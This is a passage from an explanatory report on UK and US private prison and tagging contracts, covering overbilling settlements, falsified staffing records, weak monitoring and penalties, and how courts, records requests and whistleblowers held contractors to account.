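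Serco said it had followed its honest reading of the contract and had been open about it. G4S said it had explained its billing in writing in 2009, though its new management thought it had been wrong to charge when no monitoring was happening. The courts were also at fault, since G4S had asked four times in 2012 for the paperwork in the 612-day case. But G4S received £4.90 for every day of delay, so it had little reason to press harder.

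Serco agreed in December 2013 to repay £68.5 million, according to the government's announcement, *Taxpayer compensated for overcharging as cross-government contracts review concludes*. G4S first offered about £24 million, then settled for £108.9 million in March 2014. G4S's *Ministry of Justice Agreement* (2014) divides this into a £96.4 million refund and £12.5 million for the ministry's costs. The settlement also covered two smaller disputes over the management of court buildings.

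The Serious Fraud Office investigated G4S's billing and found too little evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction. It did find that both G4S and Serco had hidden how profitable the contracts were. *The SFO secures approval of its eighth DPA with G4S*, a note by the law firm CMS, explains that the ministry could claim half of any unexpected cost savings. A company that reported its true profit therefore stood to lose some of it. One Serco subsidiary charged its parent £500,000 a month for costs that were "complete fabrications", according to Civil Service World's *Serco to pay £23m after Serious Fraud Office probe*.

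A subsidiary of each company accepted responsibility for fraud under a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a prosecution while the company pays a penalty and meets other conditions. Serco's subsidiary paid £19.2 million plus costs in 2019. G4S's paid £38.5 million plus £5.9 million in costs in 2020 (Serious Fraud Office, *SFO receives approval for DPA with G4S Care & Justice Services*, 2020). Prosecutors later abandoned their cases against two former Serco executives and three from G4S, and all five were acquitted.

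G4S gained an estimated £21.4 million by hiding its profits. Being caught cost it about £66 million, including the penalty and the return of that money. Even so, a company that put its chance of being caught below about one in three would have expected to come out ahead, ignoring lost business and damage to its reputation.

### Deductions for failure

A state can also agree a price for the service and subtract money when the company misses a target. The company then earns more by meeting the targets as cheaply as it can. Whether a deduction works depends on its size and on the chance that somebody notices the failure. A private prison in Mississippi saved $35,000 a year in wages by leaving one guard's post empty. If the state noticed only half of all vacancies, the deduction would have to exceed $70,000 to make hiring cheaper.

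The choice of target matters as much as the size of the deduction. The National Audit Office's *Electronic monitoring* (2026) examines the new tagging contract that Serco won in 2023. The ministry can impose financial penalties for missed targets but pays no bonuses for good work. One target requires Serco, in 95% of cases, to make two attempts to fit an adult's tag by midnight on the day after it receives the order. Serco met this target in February 2026, but after the two attempts it had tagged only 62% of the people it visited.

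A target for successful fittings would penalise Serco when people are out or refuse the tag, or when courts send the order late. Paying by the attempt avoids this, but a target for attempts gives the company no financial reason to visit when the person is likely to be in.

The ministry also weakened the targets when the contract ran into problems. While Serco was changing over to new systems from August 2024, the ministry formally applied only four of the contract's 14 targets, and none of the four measured whether Serco tried to fit tags promptly. The backlog of visits rose from 1,200 in May 2024 to 7,000 in October. The ministry did charge Serco the maximum penalties the contract allowed for its recorded performance, and by March 2026 Serco was meeting every target. By June 2026 the ministry had also agreed to pay Serco up to £48 million extra over the life of the contract, partly for delays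 outside the company's control.

### Payment by results

A government could pay for the result it wants, such as less reoffending, rather than for visits, beds or guards. Gentry's proposed fines for reoffending would have tied payment to that result. The Florida figures give an idea of how large the payments might have to be.

Suppose a company releases 100 young people a year and, by spending $6,123 more on each, could match the nonprofits and have six fewer reoffend. That would cost it $612,300, so the state would have to pay at least $102,000 for each of the six. But the number who reoffend in a group of 100 varies by about five in either direction through luck alone, so at that price the company could gain or lose half a million dollars in a year by chance. It would probably want a higher price to accept that risk, or prefer a contract in which only a small part of its income depended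 on results.

Luck matters less when the groups are larger. In 2015 the Ministry of Justice contracted 21 companies to supervise low- and medium-risk offenders in England and Wales. It paid them mostly for doing the work and partly for reducing reoffending. The ministry measured both the share of people who reoffended and how often they did so, because a company paid only on the share would gain nothing from helping someone who had already reoffended once. When Parliament's auditors reviewed the programme in 2019, the share had fallen by 2.5 percentage points since 2011, but the number of offences per reoffender had risen by 22%. The ministry ended the contracts early, and the public probation service took back the work in 2021.

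A smaller scheme at Peterborough prison had done better. Private investors funded support for men leaving after short sentences, and would get their money back only if reconvictions fell by at least 7.5% against a comparison group. The independent evaluation found that they fell by 9%. The support was new, and these men had previously left prison with no supervision, so there was more room for improvement than in an established service.

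Prison contracts in Australia and New Zealand have supplemented regular fees with payments for results. GEO Group's contract for Ravenhall prison in Victoria and Serco's for Auckland South both offer a bonus if people leaving the prison reoffend less than people leaving other prisons. To pay this bonus fairly, a government has to adjust for differences between the prisoners, as the studies by Mukherjee and by Bayer and Pozen did. It also has to wait years to learn whether it owes anything, and the bonus does nothing for a prisoner whom guards mistreat but who never reoffends.

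A purchaser can use a payment rule to get more of something if it can count that thing reliably. The ministry now receives live data from its tagging companies, which it lacked in 2013. Even so, in March 2026 it was still reviewing about 8,900 cases in which its records showed an active order but no tag, equal to 24% of the people who were supposed to be tagged. Some were clerical errors, and the National Audit Office found that the ministry could not yet tell how many involved people who were not being monitored.

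## How did governments monitor prison contractors, and did penalties follow?

In 2013 the Ministry of Justice had no figures of its own to check against its tagging companies' invoices. A government that buys prison places should find checking easier, because it can put its own staff inside the prison and read the duty rosters. Several American governments did this, but they often relied on the company's records and rarely deducted much from the bill when they found a fault.

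### From checklist to deduction

The federal Bureau of Prisons had one of the more elaborate monitoring systems. *Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons’ Monitoring of Contract Prisons* (2016), by the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, describes the system at 14 prisons that three companies ran for the Bureau. Each company audited its own prisons every month or two and sent the Bureau the results, along with monthly figures on matters such as staffing and assaults. The Bureau also kept two monitors at each prison, who worked through a checklist of about 70 items every month, and sent a team of specialists once a year.

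A monitor who found more than a minor fault could issue a notice of concern, and the company then had to write a corrective action plan. For a serious fault, the Bureau could also deduct money from the monthly payment. The contract assigned a share of the price to each area of work, such as 20% for security and 15% for health care, and the deduction depended on how many of the required functions in that area had failed. The last step before ending a contract was a cure notice, a formal warning that the company would lose the contract unless it fixed the problems.

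Even with all these steps, a contractor could save money by not complying. Auditors warned in 2015 that at the Reeves County prison in Texas, deductions for missing medical staff cost the operator, GEO Group, less than it would have spent on hiring them. Health staffing there was below the required level in 34 of the 37 months the auditors checked. The Bureau had at first set no minimum staffing at Reeves, to save money, and added one for guards only after a riot in 2009.

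### Falsified rosters in Idaho

A government can deduct money from a contractor's payment for missing guards only if a record shows that they were missing, and the company usually keeps that record. CoreCivic ran Idaho's largest prison under a $29 million-a-year contract that listed the posts it had to fill on every shift, usually 55 by day and 37 by night. In April 2013 the state announced that the company's records for seven months of 2012 hid nearly 4,800 hours in which required posts were empty.

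The true number of unstaffed hours was higher than 4,800. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2013), that figure came from lawyers the company had hired, and it covered only the night shift. If each night post lasted twelve hours, 4,800 hours was about 5% of the required night hours. The lawyers found about 150 more unstaffed hours in a less thorough check of the day shifts for May 2012, and a similar check of June found about 300. The company announced the 4,800 total without mentioning that it left out the day shift.

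The state had warning of the problem in December 2010, when one of its officials complained that the rosters listed some employees at several posts on the same day. An entry could give two names for one post without their hours, so a monitor could not tell whether two guards had taken turns or one of them was listed at two posts at the same time. In January 2011 the warden promised more detailed rosters. That June the state decided not to seek damages, although it had found five recent cases of an unfilled post. The detailed rosters appeared only after the falsification came to light.

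Visits by state monitors didn't expose the empty posts either. In *Kelly v. Wengler*, the appeal judge, Fletcher (2016), cites an official's testimony that prisoners said the prison was fully staffed only when the monitors were there. The company began to investigate by chance, after someone looking into an unrelated harassment complaint heard about the empty posts.

Idaho paid a daily rate per prisoner, so leaving a guard post empty did not lower the bill. CoreCivic offered to take $117,024 off one invoice, or about $24.50 for each of the 4,800 hours. At another of its prisons, the company paid new guards $12.60 an hour. If it paid similar wages in Idaho, then ignoring benefits, it saved about half as much on each missing hour as it would refund. A refund at that rate would have made understaffing unprofitable only if the state discovered more than about half of the missing hours.

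The first count probably found well under half of the understaffed hours. KPMG, the accounting firm the state hired to check, found more than 26,000, according to the Associated Press (2014). CoreCivic said this was too high by more than a third, but taking off a third would still leave about 17,000. The company eventually agreed to pay $1 million, and the state refused it a $350,000 increase for inflation, the Associated Press reported. The state police thought the company had breached its contract but had not committed a crime.

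CoreCivic faced a higher penalty for vacant posts from a federal judge. In a settlement with prisoners who had sued over violence, the company had promised to fill those posts, and the judge threatened to fine it $100 for every vacant hour beyond twelve in a month. In June and July 2013 the prison had between 18 and 41 vacant hours a day, which would have meant a fine of about $53,000 to $122,000 for a 30-day month. The judge never imposed the fine. Idaho took over the prison when the contract expired in June 2014. Because the state already owned the building, it could replace the company without finding other beds for the prisoners.

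### Unfilled posts in Mississippi

In 2022 Mississippi's state auditor demanded nearly $2 million from Management and Training Corporation (MTC), another large prison company, for guard shifts it had billed for but not filled at the Marshall County prison. The state's prison department had been paying those invoices for several years.

A company can understaff a prison without billing for absent guards or falsifying rosters if the contract uses the wrong measure of staffing. In May 2012 prisoners rioted at the Adams County prison in Natchez, Mississippi, which CoreCivic ran for the Bureau of Prisons. A guard died and about 20 people were injured. The Bureau's own review attributed the riot partly to low staffing and a lack of Spanish-speaking staff. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Prisons’ Contract with CoreCivic, Inc* (2016) examined whether staffing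 had improved since.

The contract required CoreCivic to keep security staffing at 90% or more of an agreed plan. The company reported how many people were on its payroll, regardless of the hours they worked, and counted new recruits even during their first month, which they spent in training. Using timesheets instead, the auditors found that security staffing was lower than at the time of the riot in 19 of the next 38 months. The company's reports had shown an improvement in 36 of those months. From July 2013 to March 2015, CoreCivic reported meeting the 90% minimum every month, but by the auditors' count it did so in only three of the 21.

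CoreCivic strongly disagreed, as The Natchez Democrat's *Officials disagree with report that harshly criticizes Adams County Correctional Center* (2016) reports. The company told the auditors that the staffing plan's numbers already included an allowance for leave and training, while the auditors counted only hours on duty. That is a fair objection to the comparison with the 90% minimum, but it doesn't affect the comparison with staffing at the time of the riot, because the auditors measured staffing the same way before and after.

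The Bureau agreed with the company that the contract allowed the company to report headcounts, so the auditors could not treat its reports as a breach. They calculated that a clearer contract would have let the Bureau deduct another $1.9 million between 2011 and 2015, on a contract worth about $468 million.

The Bureau also failed to notice that CoreCivic stopped reporting on five medical posts in December 2012. Over nearly three years, the prison, which held about 2,300 people, had only one doctor 43% of the time and only one dentist 69% of the time. The Bureau added a requirement for bilingual staff in June 2015, three years after the riot, but set no fluency standard or deadline. The next month, four of the prison's 367 staff spoke fluent Spanish.

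### What the monitors' checklist left out

On-site monitors could have found some of these problems by comparing the roster with the guards on duty, but the Bureau's checklist did not include this check. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the checklist also had no items on cell searches or drug tests for prisoners, although the annual inspection covered the drug tests.

The checklist's seven items on health care were mostly administrative. For example, monitors had to check the handling of hazardous waste and whether the company had taken fingerprints from prisoners who died. No item covered whether new prisoners had received a medical examination. The Bureau's own health specialist thought monitors could check this from dates on a computer, without medical training, but he was not familiar with the checklist.

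CoreCivic's Eden prison in Texas had no full-time doctor for eight months in 2013 and 2014. Throughout those months, the monitors recorded that the prison complied with all seven health items. The annual inspection then found 11 deficiencies in health services, six of them repeated from the year before. Staff had not given some prisoners with hepatitis C their prescribed antiviral drugs, and had not followed up positive tuberculosis tests.

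Some monitors did little checking of their own. One told the reviewers that he took it as "gospel" when the company said it had corrected a fault. At one prison, reported incidents nearly tripled in two years, but the monitors never reported a trend. In another case, medical staff told a prisoner who had trouble breathing to put his name on a list for an appointment. After he died, a doctor working for the Bureau criticised his care, but the company's doctor disagreed. Neither the monitor nor his supervisor felt qualified to judge, so they took no action until the next annual inspection.

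The Bureau was partly responsible for one of the worst practices. Two of the three prisons the reviewers visited put new arrivals in isolation cells for about three weeks because they had no ordinary beds free. At Eden, 71 of the 100 people in these cells had done nothing to justify being there. The Bureau had counted the isolation cells as ordinary beds and kept sending prisoners, and the contract did not allow the companies to refuse. Both wardens thought the practice was wrong, but no monitor had recorded it as a deficiency. The Bureau's director stopped it as soon as the inspector general told him.

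### Were the contract prisons less safe?

The reviewers also compared the 14 contract prisons with 14 that the Bureau ran itself, chosen for their similar size and location. All held low-security male prisoners. The reviewers gathered data for fiscal years 2011 to 2014 in eight categories, including assaults, contraband, lockdowns and complaints. The table shows monthly averages per 10,000 prisoners.

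| | Bureau prisons | All contract prisons | CoreCivic | GEO | MTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assaults on prisoners | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Assaults on staff | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Uses of force by staff | 3.8 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Fights | 4.0 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Positive drug tests | 3.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Deaths | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Complaints by prisoners | 121.5 | 72.6 | 48.6 | 74.4 | 111.5 |

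The contract prisons also had 101 lockdowns, compared with 11 in the Bureau's prisons. Their staff confiscated eight times as many mobile phones per prisoner, but two of the contract prisons accounted for 82% of those phones. Staff at the other twelve, which together held about as many people as the Bureau's 14, still confiscated more than twice as many phones as the Bureau's staff did.

GEO Group objected that the contract prisons and the Bureau's own prisons were not comparable. Foreign nationals made up 96% of the people in the contract prisons, while most of those in the Bureau's prisons were US citizens. In its letter to the inspector general, GEO argued that the contract prisoners, most of whom came from Mexico, acted together in any dispute and were more likely to belong to gangs. It also argued that contract prisons reported more incidents because the Bureau's monitors were on site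 and graded them on prompt reporting. The Bureau also cautioned against the comparison, and the reviewers acknowledged that they had been unable to measure the effect of these differences.

GEO is right that these figures can't show that private management caused the extra violence. But the differences between the companies count against GEO's own explanation. All three held mainly foreign nationals, yet GEO's prisons had more than four times MTC's rate of assaults on staff, and MTC's rate was lower than the Bureau's. Neither nationality nor private management alone can explain GEO's figures. The three companies may still have held different kinds of prisoners. One GEO prison, D. Ray James in Georgia, had 155 of the 526 assaults on staff in all the contract prisons. The other 13 contract prisons still had 371, compared with 184 in the Bureau's 14.

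GEO also claimed that the review's own data showed contract prisons were at least as safe as public ones. It correctly noted that contract prisons had fewer deaths, fewer positive drug tests and fewer allegations of sexual misconduct by staff. But it also listed "fewer uses of force", when the review shows more, both in total and per prisoner. It claimed fewer medical complaints, although contract prisons had slightly more, and fewer suicides, although each group had four.

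Low incident figures may be weak evidence that a prison was safe. MTC had the best record on violence, but in February 2015, five months after the review period, prisoners at its Willacy prison in Texas set fires and did so much damage that the Bureau ended the contract. The companies supplied much of the data, so a low figure could reflect a calm prison or poor reporting. The checklist findings are more reliable than the incident comparison because they don't depend on whether the two groups of prisoners were alike.

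### Thousands of deficiencies and two penalties

ICE's monitors and inspectors recorded many faults at immigration detention facilities, but the agency rarely imposed financial penalties for them. *ICE Does Not Fully Use Contracting Tools to Hold Detention Facility Contractors* (2019), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General, examined 106 facilities run by companies or local governments. From October 2015 to June 2018, inspectors and monitors recorded 14,003 deficiencies at these facilities, and ICE imposed two financial penalties.

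Only one of the two deductions was for breaking detention standards, after a facility had repeated failures in health care over three years. The other followed a government order about underpaid wages. Together they came to about $3.9 million, or 0.13% of the more than $3 billion that ICE paid these facilities. ICE could also have withheld money until a facility corrected a fault, but it never did. Many deficiencies were probably too minor to deserve a fine, but others were serious, such as failing to tell ICE about sexual assaults.

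ICE often excused facilities from its standards instead of penalizing them. Between September 2016 and July 2018, its local offices submitted 68 waiver requests, and headquarters approved 65, including 62 with no end date. One waiver let a facility use a tear gas ten times as toxic as the pepper spray the standards allowed. Another let a facility house people with serious criminal records alongside people who had only broken immigration rules. Some waivers may have been reasonable, for instance where a standard conflicted with state law, but ICE had no written rules for deciding which to approve.

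The contracts were part of the problem, because only 28 of the 106 included the plan that told staff how to document a failure and recommend a penalty. The inspector general interviewed 11 of the officials responsible for enforcing contracts, and they disagreed about what they could do without the plan. But missing plans can't explain everything, because all eight facilities that companies owned and ran under direct contracts with ICE had one, as did ten of the 11 that local governments provided solely for ICE. Most of the contracts without a plan were with local jails that also held other prisoners.

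The officials who enforced the contracts also had reasons to keep quiet. They answered to headquarters until 2010, when ICE placed them under the local offices that used the detention centres every day. Two said they hesitated to report breaches because they feared retaliation from their managers. Three local offices restricted the officials' travel to the centres, and one official was responsible for 22 contracts.

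The office that approved waivers also worked out how many beds ICE needed and requested new facilities. If it refused a waiver and the facility couldn't comply, it might have to find somewhere else for the detainees. This gave the office a reason to approve waivers, though the inspector general did not show that it influenced any particular decision. The monitors at Eden faced a similar difficulty because the Bureau had needed somewhere to put the people it sent there.

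### State controllers in English prisons

In England and Wales, the Criminal Justice Act 1991 put a government official, called a controller, inside each private prison. The company's director runs the prison, while the controller monitors the company's work and investigates allegations against its staff. At first, controllers also decided disciplinary charges against prisoners. This kept the decisions away from companies that might profit from finding violations, a possibility raised by Mukherjee's study of Mississippi, where companies earned more when violations delayed a prisoner's release. In 2007, Parliament gave directors the power to decide these charges.

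Controllers have less power than the supervisors in the Brazilian prisons described earlier, who held control rights. Controllers can report a harmful cut in staffing or services, but the company generally doesn't need their permission to make it.

The limits of this role became clear at Birmingham prison. G4S took it over from the public service in 2011, and prisoners rioted in December 2016. In August 2018 Peter Clarke, the chief inspector of prisons, found widespread violence and drug use, filthy conditions and staff who had lost control. He blamed the officials who monitored the contract as well as G4S. The government had kept staff in the prison throughout, but it acted decisively only after Clarke, an independent public inspector, published his findings.

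The ministry then acted within days, installing its own governor, bringing in about 30 extra officers and moving about 300 prisoners elsewhere. In 2019 it ended the 15-year contract seven years early, and G4S paid £9.9 million towards the cost of the takeover. The ministry could take over because it owned the building and had a public prison service with experienced staff. It ran the prison with fewer prisoners and more officers than G4S had, so any later improvement wouldn't show how much of the trouble had been G4S's fault.

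### Large deductions in Tennessee

The American cases so far don't show whether larger penalties would have worked. Tennessee has tried larger penalties, charging CoreCivic an average of $5.4 million a year between July 2020 and June 2022, and roughly $15 million a year from 2022 to early 2025.

If penalties had led CoreCivic to fill its posts, the penalties should eventually have fallen. The increase in penalties could partly reflect stricter enforcement, but state auditors found that the company was still breaking its staffing terms. Another disturbance occurred at Trousdale Turner in June 2025.

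The deductions may still have been too small. A company that can't attract guards at its current wages would have to raise pay for its existing guards as well as for new ones. Suppose a prison has 200 guards, needs 50 more, and has to raise annual pay from $35,000 to $40,000 to recruit them. The new guards would cost $2 million a year, and the raise for existing guards would cost another $1 million. A deduction equal only to the missing guards' wages would then cost the company less than hiring them. But guards may also be scarce at any reasonable wage, in which case larger deductions wouldn't fill the posts. Tennessee's own prisons had many vacancies too.

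Tennessee weakened the effect of its penalties by asking legislators for more money for CoreCivic. It also relied on the company for several prisons, and CoreCivic owned the building at Trousdale Turner. A 2025 law created a different penalty, which requires the state to reduce the number of prisoners in a private prison by 10% if its death rate is twice that of a comparable public one. The company loses the income from those beds, but the state can use the penalty only if it has somewhere else to put the prisoners.

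### Ending the contract

A purchaser's strongest penalty is to end the contract, and the threat seems to have worked at D. Ray James. In 2012 the Bureau of Prisons sent GEO 47 notices of concern about the prison, more than twice as many as any other contract prison received in a year, followed by a cure notice. GEO changed staff there. Prisoners assaulted staff 114 times in the 2012 fiscal year, but the company recorded one assault in 2014. A public prison of that size would have had about four. This is one case based on reported incidents, but no other sanction in the review had such a clear effect.

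In August 2016 the US deputy attorney general, Sally Yates, told the Bureau to reduce its use of private prisons and eventually stop using them. She cited the inspector general's review on safety and said that private prisons did not save much money. Contract prisons cost an average of $22,488 per prisoner a year according to the Bureau, 8% less than the $24,426 at comparable public prisons, but the inspector general warned that the prisoners and programmes differed too much for a fair comparison.

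The Bureau could consider ending its use of contract prisons because it had fewer prisoners. Their number fell by 21,653 between 2013 and the end of 2015, almost as many as the 22,660 people then in contract prisons. The Bureau's own prisons were still about 20% over capacity, so Yates planned to withdraw gradually as contracts expired.

The policy then changed with each president. In February 2017 Attorney General Jeff Sessions cancelled the Yates order, saying the order would make it harder for the Bureau to meet future needs. In January 2021 President Biden told the Department of Justice not to renew its contracts with private prisons, and the Bureau moved its last prisoners out of them in November 2022. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A company could reasonably conclude that its contracts depended more on elections and prisoner numbers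 than on how well it ran its prisons.

Biden's order also did not cover ICE, so companies could offer their empty prisons to another part of the same government. CoreCivic's Cibola County and Adams County prisons and GEO's Moshannon Valley, all among the 14 in the 2016 review, became immigration detention centres after their contracts with the Bureau ended. CoreCivic owned the Adams County prison, which had cost about $128 million to build. Losing the Bureau's contract would have hurt the company much more if no one else had wanted to use the prison.

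ICE is in a weaker position than the Bureau was in 2016 because the number of people it detains has risen sharply. To close a bad facility, ICE would have to find beds elsewhere while it is already adding sites as fast as it can. The Department of Homeland Security's purchase of four CoreCivic facilities could change this. If the government owns the building, it can replace the operator without moving the people held there, as Idaho did in 2014.

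## Could courts and the public hold prison contractors to account?

Prisoners can sue a prison contractor, journalists can request records, and employees can report false bills, all without the government's permission. All three methods have exposed serious failures, usually years after the first warning.

### Which lawsuits a prisoner can bring

If a state official violates a prisoner's constitutional rights, the prisoner can sue for damages under a federal law, section 1983. Officials have a strong defence, *qualified immunity*, which blocks the suit unless earlier law had clearly established the right.

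In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court denied this defence to guards employed by a private prison company. Ronnie Lee McKnight said that two guards at a privately run Tennessee prison had injured him with extremely tight restraints. The Court let his suit go ahead by five votes to four. Justice Breyer reasoned that immunity exists mainly to stop the fear of lawsuits from making officials timid, and that competition already protects a private prison against this. A company pays damages if its guards are too rough, and may lose its contract to a rival with a better record if they are too timid.

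Justice Scalia, dissenting, called it "fanciful" to speak of market pressure when public officials are the only buyers and spend other people's money. He expected price to decide who won a contract unless things got bad enough to cause a riot. Tennessee later gave this view some support when it sought more money for CoreCivic while penalising the company for understaffing. Scalia concluded that private guards should have immunity, but his doubts about competition support the opposite conclusion, because prisoners have more need of lawsuits if a company has little fear of losing its contract.

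Section 1983 doesn't cover people acting under federal law. Federal prisoners rely instead on a remedy the U.S. Supreme Court created in *Bivens* (1971), which lets some people claim damages from individual federal officers. John Malesko, a federal prisoner with a heart condition, lived on the fifth floor of a New York halfway house run by a private company. He said that an employee refused to let him use the lift, and that he had a heart attack on the stairs and fell. In *Correctional Services Corporation v. Malesko* (2001), the Court held, again by five to four, that he could not bring a *Bivens* claim against the company. The remedy was meant to deter individual officers, and prisoners in the government's own prisons couldn't use it against the Bureau of Prisons either.

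The dissenters warned that the ruling put prisoners' rights at risk. The majority answered in a footnote that nearly all the reported abuses involved state prisoners, who could already sue the companies. It found this unsurprising, given the Bureau's "oversight and monitoring" of its contractors. Fifteen years later, the inspector general found that the Bureau's monitoring checklist left out basic medical checks.

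In *Minneci v. Pollard* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court closed off *Bivens* claims against the company's staff as well. Richard Pollard may have fractured both elbows in a fall at a federal prison in California run by Wackenhut, now GEO Group. He said that guards forced him into a jumpsuit although he couldn't extend his arm, and that medical staff never gave him the splint an outside clinic had ordered. Eight justices ruled that he should sue for negligence under state law instead.

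The majority accepted that state law might cap Pollard's damages or make him go before an expert panel first. But a state claim is easier to win in other ways, because he would have to prove only carelessness, not the "deliberate indifference" that the constitutional claim requires. He could also make the company pay for what its employees did. Justice Ginsburg dissented (2012) because the same treatment in a public prison would have given him a federal claim. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Minneci v. Pollard* (2012), points out that the Court gave little guidance on when a state remedy would be inadequate.

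| | Constitutional claim against guards | Constitutional claim against their employer | State-law injury claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| State prisoner, private prison | Yes, without qualified immunity | Yes, usually if a company policy caused the harm | Yes |
| Federal prisoner, private prison | No | No | Yes |
| Federal prisoner, public prison | In some cases, subject to qualified immunity | No | Only against the government |

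A prisoner with a good claim may still collect little. CoreCivic has paid more than $4.4 million since 2016 to settle nearly 80 complaints about its Tennessee prisons and jails, according to the Associated Press' *Prison operator under federal scrutiny spent millions settling Tennessee mistreatment claims*. The complaints involved at least 22 deaths, and the average payment was about $55,000. The total, which excludes the company's legal fees, is about a tenth of the penalties Tennessee charged the company between 2022 and early 2025.

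Terry Childress's family received $135,000 after his cellmate at Trousdale Turner beat him to death. The family alleged in their suit that no guard came to help. Fortune (2024) reports that a judge ordered the family's lawyer to stop disparaging CoreCivic in public and to delete posts calling the prison a "death factory". The lawyer is suing over that order.

CoreCivic's shareholders did much better, receiving $56 million to settle a suit over allegedly misleading statements, according to Reutter's *$56 Million Settlement in CoreCivic Securities Violation Lawsuit*. They sued in August 2016, days after Yates told the Bureau to phase out private prisons. CoreCivic and GEO had each lost more than 40% of their market value, according to The Nation's *Obama’s DOJ Says It One More Time*. This partly supports Logan's argument that investors punish a badly run company. But the shares fell when the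 contracts were in danger, long after monitors had recorded the failures, and rallied after Donald Trump won the election.

### Work at a dollar a day

In a case about detainees' work, GEO Group argued instead that ICE had authorised its policies. ICE held Alejandro Menocal in 2014 at the company's detention centre in Aurora, Colorado, and he sued that October on behalf of the people detained there. One policy made detainees clean the common areas without pay, and those who refused faced up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. Another offered $1 a day for jobs such as cooking and laundry. Ballotpedia's *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* puts the working day at up to eight hours, and eight hours at Colorado's minimum wage then would have cost GEO $64. Menocal argued that the cleaning policy was forced labour under federal law and that the $1 wage unjustly enriched the company under Colorado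 law.

GEO relied on *Yearsley*, a 1940 Supreme Court case. The government had hired a company to build dikes in the Missouri River, and the work washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The Court held that the company was not liable because it had only done what the government validly authorised. The trial judge in Colorado rejected GEO's version of this defence in October 2022, finding that nothing in the ICE contract instructed GEO to adopt either policy. GEO appealed immediately, before trial, claiming that it shared the government's immunity from being sued.

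In February 2026 all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against GEO. Justice Kagan wrote for seven of them that *Yearsley* protects a contractor only if it acted lawfully. *Yearsley* is therefore a defence to argue in the trial court, and a contractor whose defence fails there must normally wait for a final judgment before appealing. Justices Thomas and Alito reached the same result for different reasons. The federal government had supported Menocal on this point.

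The ruling decides when a contractor may appeal and leaves open whether GEO broke the law. GEO can still win the case, and if it loses it can raise the *Yearsley* defence again on appeal. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026) notes that GEO could also ask for permission to appeal early. But contractors can no longer automatically hold up a trial by appealing when a court rejects this defence. GEO's appeal took more than three years, and by the time it failed the case was over eleven years old. In a similar case in Washington state, a court ordered GEO to pay more than $23 million, Newsday (2026) reports.

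### Getting the records

The federal Freedom of Information Act applies to government agencies, so a requester can generally get a contractor's document only if an agency holds it. Even then, the agency can withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", which includes a company. If an AI developer hires its own evaluator, there may be no government file to request.

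ICE used this exemption to withhold the daily price of a bed and the staffing plans in its detention contracts. Without the staffing plan, an outsider can't tell whether a prison has too few guards. Two advocacy groups, Detention Watch Network and the Center for Constitutional Rights, sued for the information in 2014. The government defended its secrecy with sworn statements from prison companies. One came from a former head of ICE's removal office who had since joined a detention contractor, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Immigration Detention Bed Quotas* (2015).

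In July 2016 a federal judge ruled that ICE had not shown that the information came from the companies or that it was confidential (Justice Department, *Det. Watch Network v. ICE*, 2016). Critics argue that once ICE agrees to pay a price, the price is a government decision and no longer the company's secret (Truthout, *How ICE Shields Its Financial Dealings With Private Prison Contractors*). The government accepted the ruling, but GEO and CoreCivic tried to appeal. In February 2017 an appeal court found that they had no standing (Hamblett, *Prison Companies' Bid to Withhold Documents Fails*, 2017). In 2019 the Supreme Court made it easier to show that information is confidential, so future requesters may have to rely more on the argument that a contract price doesn't come from the company.

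*The Nation* used the same law to obtain the Bureau of Prisons' monitoring reports, also after a lawsuit. Between January 2007 and June 2015, the Bureau's monitors documented 34 deaths after poor medical care in its contract prisons, at least seven of them at Adams County. After the 2012 riot there, monitors and contracting officials pressed their superiors to end CoreCivic's contract, but the Bureau renewed it in 2013 and 2015. Yates issued her order just over two months after *The Nation* published its investigation, although the inspector general's review had also come out by then.

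Courts in some states have applied records laws directly to prison companies, but this can take even longer. In December 2009, GEO paid $10 million to settle two lawsuits over a murder in a Texas jail it ran, after a jury had awarded the family $47.5 million. Clarke's *After Lengthy HRDC Litigation, GEO Group Gives Up Documents* reports that *Prison Legal News* got the settlement documents only in March 2022. Twelve years of secrecy would have made it harder for other families to know what a similar claim was worth.

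Requesters still have to sue to get records. In May 2025 ICE asked companies and local governments to suggest new detention sites around Washington, D.C., and that October the ACLU (2025) went to court to see the replies. ICE has opened sites so quickly since then that a delay of even a year could mean the public sees a proposal only after the detention centre is full.

### Employees who report false bills

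Prison employees often know about a false bill long before a monitor does, and the False Claims Act gives them a financial reason to report it. A private person can sue a contractor on behalf of the federal government, which can then take over the case. According to the Justice Department, a contractor that loses may owe three times the government's losses plus penalties, and the whistleblower receives a share. Across all kinds of federal spending, cases that whistleblowers started brought in $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion recovered under the Act in fiscal 2025, according to Steptoe's *False Claims Act Year in Review*. Several states have similar laws for their own contracts.

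Six former employees sued Youth Services International (YSI), which ran seven juvenile facilities in Florida under contracts worth about $90 million. They alleged that YSI falsified timesheets, safety checks and training records every day, and that it told managers to leave required posts empty. The state joined the suit, The Chronicle of Social Change reports. In 2016, after four years, YSI paid $2 million and gave up its Florida contracts, but maintained that the suit had no merit, according to WUSF's *State Ends Juvenile Detention Firm Contract*. No court tested the allegations. The payment was about 2% of the contracts' value, so losing the contracts was probably the heavier penalty.

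YSI grew out of Correctional Services Corporation, the company Malesko sued. That company was earlier called Esmor, according to Miami New Times' *Kids claim abuse and violence at juvenile lockup Thompson Academy*, and its guards fled the 1995 riot in Elizabeth, New Jersey.

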